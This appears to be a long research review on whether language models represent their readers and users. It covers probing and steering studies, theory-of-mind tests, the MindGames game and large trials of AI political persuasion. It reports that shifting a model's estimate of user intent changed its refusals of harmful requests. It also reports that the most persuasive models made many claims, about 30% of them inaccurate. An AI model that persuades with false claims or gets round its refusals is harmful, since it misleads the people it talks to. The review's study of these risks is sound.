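The Karel texts recorded the starting grids, every command and the results, and each command always followed the same rules. A model with the wrong idea of "turn right" would therefore make mistakes in many programs. Ordinary code is less informative because files often don't include the program's output, although tests may give the expected result. Execution traces, which record the state after each command, would supply this missing information.

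Stories describe changes more often than the resulting state. A story may report that Sophia moved the key to the box and leave the reader to work out that the basket no longer contains it. Tracking the key helps with prediction only if the story mentions it again, and many stories don't. In encyclopedic prose, by contrast, thousands of articles may depend on the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, so learning it helps repeatedly, but few of those articles describe an action and its effect.

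Prose also seldom states the rules that events follow, so a model has to infer them from examples. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models, released between 2018 and 2023, on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in giving a higher probability to a nanny tutoring a boy than to a boy tutoring his nanny, which is unlikely but possible. Kauf and colleagues also point out that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. These models are old, and later ones may do better, but the difference between impossible and unlikely events matters for a model of transitions. When an agent chooses between two actions, the results of both are usually possible, so the choice depends on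 how likely each result is.

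## What probes show about models of readers and users

In a chatbot conversation, the user who wrote the last message also reads the reply. A network that infers the user's age from that message has part of an author model. If it uses the age in writing its reply, the same representation is also part of an audience model. Conversations are therefore a good place to look for models of readers, and researchers have looked for them there with the methods that revealed a representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

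### Reading and changing a user profile

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta tuned for conversation. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 imaginary ones. For a male user, for example, they asked for a conversation with a man that reflected his gender.

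The researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token. These *reading probes* picked the right age group out of four in 98% of new conversations. Their accuracy was 94% for gender, 96% for three levels of education and 97% for three levels of socioeconomic status. The *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's last message, before the unfinished sentence mentioned the trait being predicted, and were right 91% to 96% of the time.

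Chen and colleagues then shifted the activations along the probes' directions while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They used 30 questions per attribute and produced two replies to each, for example one shifted towards "female" and one towards "male", then asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. One shift also changed a factual claim. The model normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low socioeconomic status it answered that there were no direct flights.

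The model evidently uses something connected with the user's status, but it is hard to tell what. If the imaginary children all wrote in simple words about school and toys, a shift towards "child" might only make such words and topics more likely, without the model representing the user as a child. A profile also captures only the user's state. Predicting how a user would react to hearing that there were no direct flights would require transitions as well, and these experiments did not test whether the model could do that.

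### Guesses from stereotypes

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) note that the models that wrote Chen's conversations conveyed the users' attributes mostly through stereotypes. To control for this, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, an imaginary user stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or none of these, and then asked for advice six times about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers tested chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

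The probes were trained only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information". When users didn't say which group they belonged to but mentioned stereotypically Asian things such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma's activations classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when a user asked directly, but the guess sometimes influenced other answers. After one such conversation, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food.

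Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When non-binary or white users discussed interests associated with another group, Gemma's probes classified them as the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and as the stated one in 24% to 39%. Shifting the model's activations towards the stated group largely corrected this. But when users had stated nothing, shifting activations towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often. The probe's "no information" direction evidently didn't correspond to a neutral representation of the user inside the model.

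Neplenbroek's probes are better evidence than Chen's because they had to work on wording quite different from the plain statements they were trained on. But the conversations also included the models' own replies. If a model answers a question about miso soup by recommending other Asian dishes, its reply contains words that reflect its guess about the user, and a simple word counter could detect them.

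In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on explicit statements carry over poorly to real conversations. Their scores fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. Nobody knew the real users' attributes, so the probes had to predict the model's own guesses, which the researchers obtained by asking it multiple-choice questions about the user.

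They then trained a converter to compress the activations into 128 numbers. When they inserted these numbers into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, that copy made nearly the same guesses. In Llama 3.1, shifting the compressed representation changed 78% of answers about the chosen attribute to the intended value, compared with 21% for ordinary shifts and 13% for random ones. Shifting it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, so the model doesn't store each attribute separately.

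Changing the model's estimate of the user's intent also affected whether it refused the same harmful request. This is good evidence that chat-tuned models use a representation of who is asking. Holmov and colleagues measured only the model's estimates, so their results don't show whether the representation is accurate.

### A character's belief and the facts

A reader's beliefs usually matter more for persuasion than the reader's age. Most existing experiments on beliefs study characters in stories rather than authors or readers, but a network that can distinguish a character's belief from the facts has a skill it would need to model a reader.

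In one of the stories that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. After each version, they added a statement that the pitcher contained one of the two milks. They trained linear probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

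The probes used the outputs of single attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens in a transformer. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Noor would agree with "almond" if she saw the swap and with "oat" if she didn't, so neither the milk nor what she saw is enough by itself to predict her answer. As with the lamp's button presses, a linear classifier can't predict the answer from the separate words alone.

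Without intervention, Mistral correctly answered questions about a character's belief for 95% of the stories in which the character saw the change, but only 33% of those in which she didn't. The researchers shifted the model's activations along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". Accuracy rose to 66% for stories in which the character missed the change and fell to 85% for those in which she saw it. The share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. Random shifts had almost no effect.

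The results for DeepSeek-7B-Chat were weaker. The same kind of shift raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share it got right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%, so the shift seems to have mostly replaced one kind of error with another. For Mistral, the directions also raised accuracy in predicting a mistaken character's next action from 30% to 40%, so the representation has a little use beyond the question it came from.

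### Tracking who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a larger model answers such questions. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process has four main steps:

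1. The model marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object.
2. It stores copies of both marks at the word "coffee", alongside a mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token before the answer. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the mark for "second drink", but not yet the word.
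4. The model uses this mark to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call each search a *lookback*. It works rather like finding a coat in a cloakroom by its ticket number.

They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. In the second story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. When they copied the last token's activations from a late layer, the model answered "tea" in the first story too, because it had already retrieved the word by that layer. When they copied from an earlier layer, between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story but the right answer in neither. The copied activations must have contained the drink's position instead of its name, which is strong evidence for the third and fourth steps.

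A sentence saying that Carla can observe Bob's actions changes what she knows about his bottle. Here the model appears to use another lookback, which connects the question to that sentence and retrieves information about Bob. In the early layers, the researchers could change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink by replacing the activations of that sentence. In later layers, they had to replace those of the question and answer instead. In the layers between, they had to replace both, as if the two had to match. Because there were only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

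Like the models in the boxes test, this one seems to store useful details and retrieve them when it is asked a question, without keeping a finished list of each character's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might favour this because it is useful to make a story's details easy to find when the model can't predict which ones it will need later.

In these stories, a character may not know what is in a container, but nobody holds a false belief, because nobody changes the contents of another person's container. The researchers also found the mechanism in the collection that Noor's story comes from, where characters can hold false beliefs. Each main experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how the model succeeds but not how often.

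### What chat tuning may have contributed

All the models in these experiments had received some post-training, either for conversation or to follow instructions, so their representations of users and beliefs can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone. Preference alignment directly encourages a model to represent what a user wants. Llama-2-Chat's developers also tuned it on role-played conversations, according to Chen and colleagues, and the probes were tested on similar conversations.

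*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that instruction tuning and larger size make belief representations more reliable, and that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt. This adds to the suspicion that audience models come partly from post-training. Othello-GPT, by contrast, was trained only to predict moves, so its board representation had to come from next-token prediction. The nearest equivalent for audience models is Kwon's finding that probes could read a sender's wish for praise or criticism even from two models with no post-training.

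### Floors and ceilings

High accuracy also means little if the answer is already obvious from the wording. Garg proposes reading each probe score between two limits. The *floor* is the score of a simple classifier that sees only surface features of the input, such as short sequences of letters or words. It learns from the same labelled examples as the probe but has no access to the language model. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could achieve using the full input. The probe's score then becomes

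share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe's score can't show that the model has inferred anything if surface features predict the answer as well as the full input does. This happens when surface features already reveal the answer, or when even the full input doesn't reveal it.

Garg first tested the method on a problem with known limits. Small transformers estimated an overall effect from several simulated studies, without being told how much the true effects varied between studies. When new data made this variation harder to infer, a probe's R² for it fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The ceiling, which is the highest R² the data allowed, also fell from 0.76 to 0.40, while the floor stayed at zero. The probe recovered 84% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 85% after it, so its R² fell because of the data and not because the representation got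 worse.

For Othello, Garg's floor used features such as which player had put a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored every later flip. That was enough to classify 81% of squares as mine, theirs or empty. The board follows exactly from the moves, so the ceiling is 1. A linear probe on Othello-GPT scored 0.986, which gives

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93,

or 92% with unrounded figures. Since the floor included no flips, the network must have worked out most of their effects.

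The result for users' ages is very different. A classifier that counted short sequences of words and letters in Chen's conversations identified the age group 98% of the time, the same as the reading probe. With a ceiling of 1, the calculation is

(0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0.

Even that zero isn't reliable. If the probe were one percentage point more accurate, it would recover half of the gap, and the floor has a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.99. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model represents the user's age.

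### Places, dates, truth and users compared

Garg applied the same method to Gurnee and Tegmark's place and date probes, and to probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Where the table gives two values, they are for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Scores for places and dates are R², and the others are accuracies.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of gap recovered |
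|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Othello squares, mine or theirs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Othello squares, black or white (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
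| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |
| Truth of translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | unclear |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | unclear |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | unclear |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | unclear |

The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, but the probes for places around the world still recovered most of what spelling missed. For New York City, borough names and numbers in the text may account for the whole score. The choice of test also matters when probing for truth. When statements compared two numbers, a classifier using only their wording predicted whether they were true at least 97% of the time. That classifier did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while probes trained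 on the same number comparisons were right about the translations 97% of the time.

The percentages don't rank how well models know each subject, because each floor depends on which surface features Garg allowed and how good a classifier could be trained on them. Garg also had to set the ceiling to 1 for every subject except Othello, because nobody knows the real one. A lower ceiling would raise the percentages, and a better classifier on the surface features would reduce them. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so others should check the floors before anyone relies on the exact values.

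For users, all four reading probes scored within the uncertainty of the word-counting floor, and all four control probes scored below it. Garg stresses that the imaginary conversations were written to reveal the users' attributes, so the result neither proves nor refutes that a user model exists. Even if a model represented a user's age perfectly, this test couldn't show it, because counting words worked just as well.

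Some of the clues seem to be habits of the models that wrote the conversations. The word-counting classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. Chen's quality check also suggests this, since GPT-4 agreed with the assigned age group in only 88% of conversations, ten points below the classifier, although the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. An easy improvement would be to test the probes across the two sources as well, because the classifier's lower accuracy there would leave them some room to outperform it.

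Garg's comparison concerns only what probes can recover, so it doesn't overturn Chen and colleagues' finding that steering the activations changed the model's replies. But the same clues in the wording make it harder to tell whether steering changed the model's representation of the user or just its choice of words.

### A fairer test for audience models

A fair test needs a fact about the reader that no single word or phrase gives away but that can still be inferred from the whole text, so removing the clues isn't enough. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a probe used to predict people's favourite genre, as shown by their past reviews, from a model's activations for written profiles of them. It was right 44.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common genre would have been right 53% of the time. The model may have failed to represent their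 tastes, or the profiles may not have contained enough information about them. We can't tell which without knowing how accurately the genre could be predicted from the profiles themselves.

Suppose instead that colleagues are arranging a meeting by e-mail. One message moves it from Tuesday to Thursday but goes to only some of them, and later messages may pass on the news. The next e-mail is to Priya, and whether she knows about the change depends on who received which message. An experimenter could balance the threads so that each name, day and phrase appears equally often whether or not she knows. Guessing from word counts would then be right half the time, while a careful reader could always work out the answer. A probe that was right 90% of the time would recover 80% of the gap between those two accuracies.

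This would be much closer to Othello, because each message can change what Priya knows, just as each move can change the colour of a disc. The experimenter could also shift the activations from "Priya knows" to "Priya doesn't know" without changing the thread. If the model uses this information, its next e-mail should be more likely to explain the new date, but its answers about when the meeting is should stay the same.

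Kwon's study comes close to the e-mail test, but its model only had to understand an opening clause, not combine several messages. Running the e-mail test on the same model before and after chat tuning would also show whether next-token prediction had been enough.

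## Whether persuasion requires a model of the audience

A message can change a reader's mind even if its sender knows nothing about that reader. A "bridge closed" sign changes the plans of almost every driver who meant to cross, whatever else those drivers think. So a chatbot that changes people's minds doesn't necessarily represent what they believe or predict how they will react.

In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of it. The associative form links cues to behaviour. The causal form treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so it also covers how behaviour would change if a belief or desire did. Someone who uses the causal form to decide what to say in a conversation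 has what they call *planning theory of mind*.

Suppose a friend is wondering whether to become vegan. A persuader that relies on associations might recite the usual arguments, while one that plans would find out whether this friend cares most about animals, the climate or quick dinners, and then work out which argument would change the decision. Even a reliable association can mislead a persuader, as in the earlier example of car sellers who wrote "final offer" only to desperate buyers.

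### How much knowledge of the reader can add

Let p(m, r) be the probability that message m persuades reader r. A sender who can't tell readers apart does best by sending everyone the message with the highest average. A sender who knows each reader can pick the best message for each one. The difference between their success rates is

V = E_r[max_m p(m, r)] − max_m E_r[p(m, r)],

where E_r is the average over readers.

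For example, a water company wants its customers to install meters. Half of them worry about bills and half about drought. A letter of general facts persuades 60% of both groups. A letter about bills persuades 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and a letter about drought does the reverse. Knowing each customer's worry raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, so V is 20 percentage points. If the matching letter persuaded only 62%, V would be 2 points, however well the company understood its customers.

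A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a sender models individual readers, and a small benefit from knowing them may only mean that readers react alike. The general letter does depend on the fact that facts tend to persuade readers, but a sender could have learned this from a crude model of the average reader or copied other letters.

### A game that punishes indiscriminate facts

Moore and colleagues used a game, MindGames, in which general-purpose messages rarely work. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three attributes, so there are nine facts in all. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target lacks four of the facts and starts out preferring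 C. If it learned all four, it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns two of them and not the other two.

In one example, the persuader wins by disclosing that option A would speed up development, which the target likes, and that option C would reduce safety. If the persuader also discloses that option B would increase both speed and public trust, the target chooses B instead. What to leave out therefore depends on the target's knowledge and values. In the *revealed* version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and a single well-chosen message is enough to win. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to find out by asking.

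In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest value according to its assigned preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it. A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

(7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

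The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the probability of then including both useful ones. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures. The researchers set the chance level for this experiment higher, at 10%.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, won 65% of the revealed games but only 6% of the hidden ones. People won 22% of the revealed games and 29% of the hidden ones. In the hidden games, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts. Its success rate was close to the 7.4% that a persuader would get by disclosing five facts at random. People disclosed an average of 2.5 facts and asked more questions about the bot's information and preferences, 6.1 per game compared with o3's 4.7.

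Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind and probably relies on associations. But to win the revealed games, o3 had to select facts that would move this particular target towards A and withhold those that would move it towards B, and it did so almost three times as often as people did. It seems to have had a usable rule for how a message m changes a target in state r, but in the hidden games it failed to find out r. Moore and colleagues think that matching facts to the listed preferences could be enough to win the revealed games. They also acknowledge that o3's failure in the hidden games could come from weak multi-step planning, or from being unused to such an uncooperative partner.

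### Human targets

In the second experiment, people played the target. The researchers assigned them values and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what a target cared about. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

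| Target | Persuader | States hidden | States revealed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rational bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

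Against human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in every comparison, but its lead was statistically significant only when the states were revealed. In the second experiment's games where the states were hidden, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game about what the target knew or wanted and still won about half the time.

To see whether o3 had found the right facts, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden games of the second experiment, the disclosures made by o3 and by the human persuaders would each have persuaded the bot 2% of the time. Both therefore succeeded by means that the bot would have ignored. This is partly because the bot kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas people may have given way to the persuader because they lost nothing by it. Departing from the bot's choice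 rarely left the targets worse off. Across the second experiment, they made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time.

Persuaders also seem to have changed what people valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Such an argument might sway a person but not a bot with fixed preferences, and choosing it may require some idea of what that person cares about. The bot game therefore can't detect every kind of audience model. It is good evidence that o3 didn't plan its disclosures around a hidden state, but weaker evidence that o3 represented nothing about the people it persuaded.

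### One game and an older model

The experiments with human targets were small. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18. The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of the 422 in the third because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. In the third experiment, o3 did much better when the states were revealed, but the improvement was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed these exclusions, so it is only weak evidence that o3 made good use of information about its audience.

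The 2026 study tested only o3. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested five other models with the same bot. It also supplied the results for people in the first experiment. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did 11 percentage points worse than people in the hidden ones. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. The failure is therefore not limited to o3, but all six models are now old and all the results come from one game.

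*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found more favourable results in two games without conversation. In one, the player was an employee who repeatedly chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people. These opponents revealed something about their strategy with every move, so GPT-5 didn't have to think of asking about it. The results support the idea that eliciting a hidden state is a separate difficulty from reasoning about it.

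The inspection game also shows that a player can do better without accurately predicting the other player. Sohail and colleagues asked three other models to predict the employer's next choice before making their own. This raised the average payoff of all three, for example from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, about as much as people earned. But only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance; DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. One possible reason for the higher payoffs is that groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more.

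### What makes chatbots persuasive

MindGames tests whether a persuader can choose a few facts for one target, and it penalizes disclosing too much. Ordinary political persuasion has no comparable penalty. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. In a typical condition, the models shifted opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

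The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Ten times more pretraining compute, with identical chat tuning | 1.83 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained on belief change (Llama 3.1) | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (Llama 3.1) | 0.26 |
| Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
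| Personalisation | 0.43 |

These figures come from separate comparisons, so they aren't shares of a single total. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. The 0.26 points from fine-tuning were not statistically significant.

To personalise their arguments, some models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it in the prompt, while others were also trained with demographic and political information. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to use techniques that depend on understanding the other person, such as reframing an argument in terms of their moral values, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

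The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion on average, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Among commercial models post-trained by their developers, they explained 75%. The claims didn't have to be true. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of fewer than 6 claims and 16% inaccurate. But telling a Llama model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

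### Experts and the advantage of volume

A second set of trials compared newer models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much more persuasive the models were.

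| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

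The models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89. Once the researchers adjusted for it, whether the persuader was a person or a model made no clear difference.

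Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might help partly because a longer list is more likely to contain the argument to which a particular person is most receptive. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being that argument. Twelve claims would have a 46% chance of including at least one such argument, and 37 claims would have an 85% chance. A persuader who already knew the right argument would need only one claim. A persuader who knows less about the audience can therefore compensate by making more claims. This fails in MindGames because some extra facts push the target towards the wrong proposal.

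The models could therefore have outperformed experts without a better audience model, though they may have had one. The slowed-down models still did as well as coached elite debaters, who presumably have some idea of how listeners react. The researchers had also given the models useful knowledge about audiences by telling them to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the 2025 trials.

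The advantage extended to a small real decision. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the amount people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence on average, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence. The researchers again prescribed a strategy that had worked in an earlier study. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect and the effects on donations were no longer detectable.

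### What this implies about learning from text

If predicting text had taught models how individual readers react, information about a reader should help them choose what to write. The 0.43-point gain from personalisation is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because models without a profile could still read what the person wrote during the conversation. The result measures only what the profile added to that. Also, if people respond to much the same arguments, V is small and even a perfect audience model would gain little. In the 2026 trials, the models had a significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups.

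Other studies of personalisation disagree. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive and cites an experiment in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. This is apparently the experiment that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes as a comparison of GPT-4, given demographic information, with human debaters. If so, the figure may combine the effects of personalisation and of using GPT-4 instead of a person. *Sensed but Not Told* adds that other large studies found personalisation had little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

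*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) used a more informative control: donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person. These consistently did worse than generic appeals, while correctly personalised ones did better in one of two studies. Readers' reactions therefore depend on whether an appeal fits them. Misjudging the reader may hurt an appeal more than judging correctly helps it, which would make a generic message full of facts a safe choice.

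The results on post-training are harder to reconcile with the idea that text prediction teaches audience effects. In the 2025 trials, fine-tuning Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues barely helped. A second method used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate *reward model* to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the best predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points and made an 8-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

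The reward model, which was learned from recorded reactions, is close to a model of actual readers. If the Llama models had already learned from pretraining which of their replies would work, and had used this to choose replies, the reward model would have added little. It also seems to have done more than pick replies with more facts, since the 1.15 claims it added per conversation, at 0.30 points each, would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. But the Llama models may have had relevant knowledge that their ordinary way of choosing replies didn't use, as was apparently the case for the models trained on Upworthy headlines. The gain was also much smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

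Pretraining still contributes a great deal. The smallest and largest open models with identical chat tuning differed about 5,000-fold in pretraining compute. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, this corresponds to almost 7 points, twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Larger models may have learned more about readers, but they have also learned more facts and write better arguments, and the trials don't separate these effects. The evidence is consistent with text prediction supplying the arguments and perhaps a rough sense of what persuades people in general, while post-training and prompting get the model to use them. This is a weaker claim than saying prediction alone produces a model of how particular readers will react.

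### What theory-of-mind tests measure

Written tests seem to support a stronger conclusion. In the classic false-belief test, Sally leaves her sandwich on a table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 solved 75% of one set of false-belief problems, about as many as six-year-old children do. In other studies, it matched or exceeded adults on indirect requests and on chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-4 is an old model, and later ones may well score higher.

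Other researchers changed small details of such stories, in ways that shouldn't confuse a person, and models failed. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether "having" theory of mind means giving the same answers as people or reaching them by the same computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence concerns the computation.

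A test can also be invalid, meaning that it measures something other than the intended ability. A model can predict where Sally will look by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing her belief. Developers may also train new models on published test questions, which raises scores without changing how the models reason. Complicated versions of the altered stories may test general reasoning more than theory of mind, in which case failing them is little evidence about whether a model represents beliefs.

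This dispute is narrower than the question of audience models. A network could predict people's reactions by a method that no human uses and still pass all four tests for an audience model, so evidence that a model doesn't reason like a person doesn't show that it lacks an audience model. High scores don't show that it has one either. Researchers have found internal representations of characters' beliefs in some models, but this doesn't establish that those models use them to persuade.

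Most written tests also have the model read about Sally without having to decide what to tell her. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to work out what to do about them, which resembles o3's difficulty in the hidden games. They also cite work in which instruction-tuned models outperformed children on several such tests. The explanation suggested in that work is that tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication. If so, even good scores on valid tests wouldn't show that next-token prediction was enough.

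A better persuasion trial would prevent a model from compensating for poor knowledge of its audience by making more claims. Researchers could limit the model to three claims per conversation and give it a correct profile of the other person, someone else's profile, or no profile. They could also measure beforehand which claims persuade which kinds of people, to determine V. If V was large and the correct profile made little difference, the model would have failed to use information about its audience.

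## Whether persuasive skill is still ahead of agentic competence

Before ChatGPT was released, some people predicted that AI would learn to persuade people sooner than it learned to carry out long tasks. Both abilities have improved so much since then that any comparison between them should include the date it was made.

### The early predictions

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Wei Dai, who imagined software that would take any conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments. Such a system could be very persuasive without being able to plan beyond the next message.

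Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, explained why AI might become skilled at persuasion before strategic planning. A developer can train a system to persuade in conversations that last minutes or hours, whereas strategic planning means acting over days or years. The developer can also train the system to imitate skilled persuaders, and can get quick feedback by asking listeners what they think as soon as a conversation ends. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI. However, she cautioned that the opinions people report right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do, and that evolution has probably made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers.

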